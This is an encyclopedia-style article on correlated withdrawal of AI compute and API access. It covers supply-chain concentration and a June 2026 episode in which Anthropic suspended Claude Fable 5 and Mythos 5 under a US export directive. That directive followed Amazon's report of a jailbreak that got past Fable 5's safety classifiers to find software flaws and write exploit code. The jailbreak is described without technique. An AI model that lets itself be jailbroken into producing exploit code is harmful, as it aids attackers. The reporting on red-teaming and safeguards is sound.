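# Correlated withdrawal of AI compute and API access during incidents

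## What it means for AI services to be withdrawn together

Correlated withdrawal is the loss of AI models or computing power across many products at about the same time, for connected reasons. Suppose a small company sells dental clinics booking software that answers patients' messages using a language model, a program that produces text. The company rents access to the model from a cloud provider, a business that rents out computers and often resells other companies' models. The cloud provider gets the model from the developer that trained it. If the developer decides to stop serving the model, patients who write to their clinics get no answer, even though the software company made no mistake and never had a contract with the developer. A bank's help desk and thousands of other products that use the same model stop working in the same minute.

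When a single product fails, its users can switch to a competitor, unless the competitor rents the same model. How often users are left without that alternative depends on which companies supply which products.

### From chips to users

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organization as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. The recipient is downstream.

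The supply chain for AI services starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes many of the most advanced ones. The chips' owners install them in large numbers in data centers, buildings with the power and cooling to run them. Cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the computing capacity of these machines, which is known as compute. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need compute to train a model and then to run it each time someone sends a request.

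Other companies' software sends requests through an application programming interface, or API. A customer can use the developer's own API, a reseller, or a routing service that forwards each request to one of several models according to price or availability. The reseller is often a cloud provider, which bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) explains. The downstream product, such as the booking software, comes next in the chain, followed by the end user, such as the patient.

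Companies seldom operate at only one step of the chain. Amazon rents compute to Anthropic, sells Anthropic's Claude models to its own cloud customers, owns a stake in the company and competes with it. In one of the ties that Cen and colleagues collected, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft. They therefore treat the chain as a network, in which a company can be upstream of a partner in one deal and downstream of it in another.

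A company at any of these steps can cut access, and the damage depends on the step.

| Where the cut falls | Who loses access | What usually still works |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Nobody at once; new capacity comes late | Models on chips already in place |
| A data center | Everyone whose requests run on those machines | The same models at other sites, if those have room |
| A cloud provider stops renting machines to a developer | Users of whatever the developer ran there | Whatever the developer runs elsewhere |
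| A cloud provider stops reselling a model | Customers who buy the model through that cloud | The same model from the developer or another cloud |
| A developer stops serving a model | Every product on that model, whichever way it buys | Other models |
| A routing service shuts down | Its own customers | The same models, bought directly |
| A provider closes one account | One customer and that customer's users | The model, for everyone else |

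Nobody has a full count of the deployments that would be withdrawn together. Cen and colleagues come closest. They used a language model to extract supply, funding and partnership ties from more than 13,000 public documents. Counting only established supply ties, they find 1,018 organizations within two steps downstream of Amazon, 924 within two steps of Anthropic and 852 within two steps of OpenAI. These counts omit the dental software company, which never issued a press release about its model supplier. They also include some organizations that a cut would not affect, because Amazon's customers are two steps from Anthropic even if they have never used Claude.

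Cuts near the top of the chain also differ in speed. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing includes natural disasters, tensions with China and trade restrictions among the events that could interrupt its supply of chips from Taiwan, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Such an interruption would affect the company over months, while the chips it already has keep working. Losing a big data center would affect it within seconds. Anthropic warns investors that its other sites might not be able to make up for such a loss, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports.

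### What counts as a withdrawal

A withdrawal is a provider's decision, free or compelled, to stop serving a model, computing power or an account that was in use. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) mentions a compelled withdrawal, the June 2026 shutdown of two Claude models. Anthropic acted under an order but still had to decide how to comply.

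An outage is an unintended loss of service, such as when a cable breaks or a faulty update crashes the servers. Users see much the same error message in an outage as in a withdrawal, but the two end differently. Engineers usually fix an outage within hours, and everyone involved wants them to succeed. A withdrawal lasts until someone reverses the decision or an authority lifts an order, and customers have little basis for guessing when that will be.

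Three everyday events resemble a withdrawal. The scheduled retirement of an old model meets the bare definition, since a provider decides to stop serving something in use. However, customers know the date months ahead, so they can test a replacement and move over one by one, and their losses do not fall on the same day. It makes sense to reserve "withdrawal" for cuts that leave too little time for this. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer may send per minute, slows the service but does not stop it. When a model refuses a single request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon, the next request from the same account goes through as usual.

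The definition is harder to apply when a developer sells a service under one name with several models behind it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has documented GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower one that reasons at greater length, and a router that picks between them. Suppose the developer of such a service switches off the slower model overnight and sends everything to the fast one. Every request still gets an answer, but the definition counts this as a withdrawal because the provider decided to stop serving a model that was in use. That seems right, since a product that relied on the slower model for hard questions has lost it. The product's owner may not notice for weeks, because no error message appears.

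The other test is whether the provider could physically have kept the service running. Suppose engineers discover a flaw that shows some customers' data to other customers, and they switch off the API for three hours while they fix it. The status page will probably list this as an "outage", but it is a withdrawal, if a short and sensible one, because the servers were working and the company could have accepted the risk and kept serving. If the cooling system fails and engineers power down the machines before the heat destroys them, that is not a withdrawal. The engineers shut the machines down deliberately in this case too, but the machines were minutes from failing on their own.

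### Why losses coincide

Two services can disappear in the same week by chance. When the losses are connected, the connection takes one of four forms.

The simplest way for services to be withdrawn together is a common cause, a single event that removes several of them directly. For example, a flood closes a data center where two rival developers run their models, and both services go down. Withdrawal can also spread by imitation, when the people running a service decide to withdraw it because others have withdrawn theirs. They may take the other withdrawals as a warning, or fear being the last provider still serving. For example, a developer takes its chemistry model offline after a safety scare, and a week later a rival does the same, even though it has found nothing wrong with its own model.

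In overload spillover, users of a lost service move to others and exceed their capacity, so a second service can become unavailable without anyone at that company deciding to withdraw it. If one coding assistant fails at 9:00 a.m., for example, its customers may have overloaded another by 9:30. Lastly, providers may explicitly agree to stop service together. Three cloud companies might agree, for instance, to cut off any customer that one of them catches running a fraud ring.

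These causes are easy to confuse from outside. If two developers pull similar models within days of each other, the second may have copied the first, or both may have received the same letter from a regulator. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each company had been told and when, not just the dates of withdrawal. Spillover is easier to identify because traffic at the second provider should rise before its service fails.

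The distinction also matters in practice to a customer who pays for a fallback, a second model or provider that receives requests when the first is unavailable. A fallback helps in a flood if the second provider's machines are somewhere else. It doesn't help if a pact covers both providers. In a spillover, it may help customers who switch early, though their requests also use up the second provider's capacity.

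### How concentrated the supply is

Correlated withdrawal matters more because the market is concentrated rather than split among thousands of suppliers, though how concentrated it is depends on what one measures.

Ownership of the machines is the most concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch roughly converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on its peak arithmetic speed, and its records do not cover every owner. The rental market is a little less concentrated. Amazon had 26% of worldwide cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).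 AI-specific services make up only about a third of that $167.7 billion market, so the split for AI alone could differ.

Anthropic and OpenAI stand out among the model developers that American businesses pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's combined rocket and AI company. The first two shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of customers paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is about half of the customers that paid for AI.

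That overlap is mildly encouraging, because a firm with accounts at two providers has an alternative if one becomes unavailable. But it is weak evidence of a working fallback, since the marketing department may use one model and the programmers the other, and neither group may have ever tried to switch. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes that Ramp's figures show which firms pay which provider but not how much they use, and that the sample is skewed heavily toward the United States.

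Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some of these companies presumably build products for others, so withdrawing service from a few paying customers could still affect a great many users. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies. According to The Decoder, the survey found that OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models, and the executives expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together to receive 89% in 2026. The survey predates April 2026, when Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's count. The ranking of the leading providers changes quickly, though the group itself has been small and fairly stable.

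Economists often sum up such shares in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared shares of all companies:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If *n* companies have equal shares, the HHI is 1/*n*, so 1/HHI is the number of equal companies that would produce the same concentration. Cen and colleagues apply this to business ties mentioned in public documents, defining a company's share as its share of the ties. The compute and hardware network has 740 companies and an HHI of 0.054, so it is as concentrated as a network of about 18 equal companies. The model network has 1,204 companies and is as concentrated as one of about 28 equal companies. The researchers began their search from 36 large model providers, which makes large companies more prominent in the data and raises the measured concentration. They also count ties with large and small customers equally, which has the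 opposite effect, and they think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

These measures treat each step of the chain separately, so they miss how much the same few companies depend on one another at several steps. Anthropic is the clearest example because its prospectus had to disclose the details. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, Hindustan Times reports. If Anthropic withdraws a model, customers lose access through all three clouds at once, so these are not independent ways to buy Claude. Anthropic also runs Claude on these companies' machines. It has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and it says that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming". A break with one of them could therefore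 remove both a sales channel and some of the compute behind the other channels. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier, confidential version of the filing that reliance on so few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute".

Epoch AI describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as almost entirely dependent on the five big owners for compute, so a customer who falls back from Claude to an OpenAI model may still be relying on the same cloud provider. Newer suppliers are reducing this dependence somewhat. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, and SpaceXAI now holds 3% of the cloud market by Synergy's count, as ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports. SpaceXAI is also Anthropic's rival, so relying on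 it is awkward in some of the same ways as relying on the big five.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's working supply of compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta were probably using less than half. If one of these developers stopped serving its models, other models could in principle run on machines outside this group, though most of those machines are presumably already in use. Epoch also thinks the top developers may take a much larger share of compute within a few years.

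## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic stopped serving its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to all customers. A few hours earlier, the US government had forbidden the company to supply them to foreign nationals without a license. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone, including people who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft or in products built on it. The models had been out for three days. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after more than two weeks of negotiation.

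### From release to Amazon's report

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different sets of safeguards. Anthropic released both on June 9. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that could help with a cyberattack.

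Accounts from Anthropic's side suggest that it had some reason to think the government accepted the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company says Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval.

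Trust between Anthropic and the government was low, partly because of a dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report about another reason, which was how Anthropic chose the organizations that could use an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic had given the government the names of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and officials had approved them. It later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

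Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled for another purpose, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the risk AI-driven attacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then held an emergency meeting with colleagues, according to Digital Today, citing Politico.

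### The call and the letter

Many accounts of Friday, June 12 mistakenly merge a telephone call with a letter that arrived more than four hours later.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. The models stayed up past the 2:30 p.m. deadline. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter was the export control directive. It required a license from then on and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, Reuters reports.

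The letter's license requirement applied immediately, and Anthropic posted notice of the suspension about three and a half hours after receiving the letter. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account of the episode by the law firm Spencer Fane, incorrectly gives Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter, which makes the company appear to have rushed to obey a legal order. The 90-minute deadline applied to a separate demand, which Anthropic was free to refuse and did.

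Digital Today gives a third figure, reporting that the administration asked Anthropic to take the models down within 24 hours. However, NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which summarizes the same Politico report, says the discussions lasted 24 hours. That reading seems more likely, given how soon the letter followed.

The two sides disagree about whether the 90 minutes were the end of a failed negotiation or the start of one. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that before the ultimatum, the government had given no sign that it saw the model's export as a threat.

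Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could be reached by phone. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites an official who says the company claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denies that there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that Amodei himself took about an hour and a quarter. Both times may be correct, since other executives could have called back sooner.

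### Why Americans lost the models too

Lutnick required a license before any export or transfer of the two models to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included "deemed exports", which occur when a controlled technology is given to a foreign national inside the United States. The requirement therefore covered transfers to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, a customer in Toronto, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

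CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Under its terms, American users could have kept access to both models. Anthropic says it cut them off because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An API request carries a key that identifies a customer's account, but not the person typing or that person's citizenship. An internet address gives a rough location, so Anthropic could have blocked foreign countries fairly quickly, but foreign nationals living in the United States would still have had access. Checking nationality is harder when Claude runs inside another company's product. To learn the nationality of a patient who writes to a dental clinic whose booking software runs on Claude, Anthropic would have to ask the cloud provider,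 which would have to ask the software company, which would have to ask the clinic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the same duty could fall on Anthropic's customers. A company might have to control access through internal tools and through autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and send requests to the model without a person at the keyboard.

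Cutting off everyone was probably the only safe way for Anthropic to comply that evening, because it faced criminal penalties for mistakes and had no list of approved users. Serving some Americans was possible in principle, since Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations two weeks later with the government's approval. But that list was short, officials had agreed to it beforehand, and few people had ever used Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a commercial model that Anthropic describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

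The outcome was also what officials had asked for at 1 p.m. It is unclear whether Lutnick's department chose a nationality rule because it would force a full shutdown, or simply used the form that export law offers. Either way, customers lost access, including those with American passports or contracts with American cloud providers.

### Amazon's several roles

Amazon, which set off these events, was Anthropic's investor, cloud provider, reseller and competitor. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Herrera and Nolan, and was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* (2026) notes that the order affected none of the competing models that Amazon sells.

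There is little evidence that Amazon used the government to hurt a rival. Amazon went to Anthropic before it went to officials, and it stood to lose sales of Fable 5 and perhaps some of the value of its stake in Anthropic. Sources familiar with Amazon say Jassy told Bessent he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. The government may also have approached Amazon first. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private, which is consistent with either side having made the first approach.

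Still, a conflict of interest does not require a bad motive. Amazon decided what to test, whom to tell and how alarming to make it sound, and it had competing financial interests in the result. Herrera and Nolan think it almost certain that Jassy knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration, though not that he expected export controls. Some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched".

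At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which does not name them or say what they reported. Officials had more evidence for the order if each company had found its own way around the safeguards than if the others had only heard about Amazon's result. Anthropic wrote that evening that it understood one potential jailbreak had been reported to the government. This suggests that the others were repeating Amazon's result, but Anthropic may not have known everything officials had heard.

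### The dispute over the danger

Officials made two complaints, one about Anthropic's conduct and one about the model. On conduct, a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" about the release. The source said "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. According to Nolan's summary, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, he refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

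Officials regarded Mythos as a step above anything else on the market. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Reuters reports that Lutnick described the risk as diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Semafor's unnamed sources went further, saying the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, as Nolan notes, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

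Anthropic responded by testing whether weaker models could produce what Fable 5 had produced in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that all eight models it tried on the report's single attack demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If that is right, attackers could still get everything in the report from other models after Fable 5 went offline.

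Outsiders largely took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask, and that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Reuters reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the most telling support came from researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. They tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

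The tests show that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but they don't show how far someone more determined could have taken the same method. An official who believed that Mythos had unique abilities might care more about the second question. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to let through only requests that look clearly safe, which means they block many that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers therefore gets answers to those harmless requests, and Anthropic replies that the Amazon jailbreak went no further than this. It also says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, in thousands of hours of attempts before the release.

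That is a reasonable argument, though it comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. Anthropic's description of the finding also changed somewhat. On June 12 it mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its June 30 account, which followed two weeks of reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, also mentions the code demonstrating an attack. The demonstration may well have been trivial, but an official who heard about it on June 11 would have had more cause for alarm than the first statement suggests.

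The officials' complaint about Anthropic's conduct is harder to dismiss than their complaint about the model. Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for a few days while it investigated, and its customers would have lost less than they did. But Anthropic had no real choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, because the deadline was 90 minutes and a fix that satisfied the government took more than two weeks. A company that withdrew a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak could also hardly keep any model in service, since most experts say every current model has some. The central disagreement is whether a jailbreak is alarming in itself or only when it gives an attacker something new.

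On the public evidence, the finding looks minor and the order looks disproportionate. Months of distrust probably explain the order better than Amazon's report does. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers a model that customers only use remotely. Members of Congress had already sent Lutnick questions in a June 18 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026).

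### How the loss traveled downstream

Fable 5 had spread quickly in the three days it was available. AWS (2026) announced at launch that Amazon's cloud customers could use it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, or through a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had added it to its coding assistant, Copilot, on the web, on phones and in half a dozen programs that developers use to write code.

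Status notices record how the cut moved through these channels. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves Amazon's. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) contains the notice from Netlify, a website-hosting company whose AI Gateway passes customers' requests on to models. The following sequence combines these notices with the times that Anthropic and Axios give.

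| Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts the suspension, covering its chat site and its API |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| By about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| June 13, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway are failing |

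Amazon's notice shows how the order moved from one company to the next. The government wrote only to Anthropic, which then asked Amazon to revoke access, and Amazon did. GitHub (2026) cited Anthropic's announcement when it suspended Fable 5 across all of Copilot that day. None of these companies had to decide whether the model was dangerous, so the withdrawals had a common cause rather than resulting from imitation. A customer who bought Fable 5 from two clouds to have a backup lost access through both.

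GitLab's incident record gives the closest view of the effects inside a downstream product. GitLab hosts software projects and offers an AI assistant, Duo, whose chat feature lets users pick a model from a menu. Fable 5 stayed on the menu after the suspension, and anyone who picked it got an error message. The errors accumulated in the chat service until they triggered GitLab's internal alarms. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) attributes the incident to the export control directive and rates it severity 3.

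GitLab's engineers could not restore Fable 5, so they removed it from the assistant and from the gateway that connects the assistant to outside models. Error rates fell and the alarms stopped, but users still had to choose another model by hand, as they had since the incident began.

This was a mild case because the user could pick another working Claude model from the menu. An agent running overnight with Fable 5 written into its settings would have failed until morning, with nobody there to pick a replacement. National Law Review also identifies a risk in software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company using such software could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone there deciding to. GitHub, however, left the model off by default for its business customers, so companies whose administrators had not turned it on lost nothing.

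The suspension came so early that few products can have relied on Fable 5 for anything essential. The same order would have done far more damage if companies had built around the model for a year. But British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to Al Carns, a British MP whom Nolan quotes. Politicians in Britain and France took the episode as proof that their countries should not depend on AI that a foreign government can switch off.

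Status pages can be a misleading measure of such events. IsDown filed the suspension as a "minor" outage, while Pingoru filed Amazon's share of it as a "major" incident. Netlify marked its own incident as resolved on June 15, after two days and an hour, presumably because it had done all it could, but the model stayed offline until July 1. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5 as a new arrival on June 9 but have no June entry for its removal. Adding up durations from records like these would miss most of the time that users went without access.

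### The return

Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress" and allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for selected organizations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore returned to government-approved users while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. In the same weeks the administration asked OpenAI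 to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, to find security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own website, API and coding tools.

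Customers of the cloud platforms had only a promise of access "as quickly as possible". The delay was short, at least at Amazon. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a tester found the model working again on July 1, with some differences between regions. Copilot regained access that evening (GitHub, 2026), and Google's and Microsoft's customers did soon after.

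Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When that happens, the user sees a notice and the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8. Programmers therefore face a small, continuing inconvenience because Anthropic blocked a method that, by its own tests, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that the model had got worse. The diverted requests could partly explain those complaints.

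Anthropic also promised the government more involvement in future releases. Designated agencies will get earlier access to models that matter for national security and to their safeguards, and Anthropic's staff will work alongside the government's testers before a broad release. The company also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to set aside teams and computing power for joint research. It is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

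More testing may not have prevented the shutdown. The government had taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before June 9, and Amazon still found the jailbreak. Other researchers will find jailbreaks in future models. Sharing information faster may help more, since on June 12 the two sides were arguing about what a report meant before they had gone through it together.

Mythos 5 took longer to return in full. In the week that Fable 5 came back, Mythos 5 was available only to roughly 100 approved US organizations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

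## How the June shutdown affected rival developers and their customers

The June 12 order covered only two models, both Anthropic's. Within two weeks, however, the US government had drawn OpenAI into the same dispute by asking it to hold back its next model, and a Chinese developer was promoting its own model as one that no change of rules could take away. OpenAI's customers lost much less than Anthropic's did. Chinese developers gained publicity and investors' money. They also gained users all summer, but that growth began before the shutdown and was due more to price than to the shutdown.

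### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go only to a small group of partners at first because the government had asked for this. The Information reported on a memo in which Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the administration had agreed to a general launch by July 7. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9.

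This was a delayed launch rather than a withdrawal, because no product depended on GPT-5.6 yet. OpenAI kept serving its older models, and most customers waited 13 days for a model they had never had. But the delay removed an alternative to Fable 5. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch", according to SmarterX. From June 26 until Fable 5 returned on July 1, the public could use neither company's best model. Customers looking for a replacement that week could not have known that the gap would last only five days.

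A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, discussed the model with Altman on June 24. He wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it.

Officials' alarm about models that are good at hacking therefore seems to have caused both cases. It is less clear that the order against Anthropic led to the request to OpenAI. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that called for voluntary testing before release, and OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI might have staged the release in some way even if Amazon had never found the jailbreak. But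 it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the number to about 20. The Fable 5 episode is the most likely explanation for these strict conditions. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic refuse a request and receive a binding order a few hours later, which presumably made OpenAI less willing to refuse.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the terms but argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. Altman made a narrower complaint, writing that a required period of extra testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". That distinction seems fair, since officials can test a model for two weeks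 without choosing who else uses it in the meantime.

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing. OpenAI also called its participation voluntary, but it sent the government names of customers and received feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Roytburg and Nolan that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Even David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

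For customers, a check before release is still much less disruptive than a shutdown after it. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If officials had raised the same concerns a week after an open launch, companies might have lost a model they had started to build on. But the government had also helped test Fable 5 before its release, and this testing did not prevent the shutdown.

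### Where Fable 5's users went

Fable 5's users could easily switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Most of Anthropic's customers had never moved off the older models. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that routes requests from software to models from many developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that during Fable 5's first four days, it received 22 requests on the gateway for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8.

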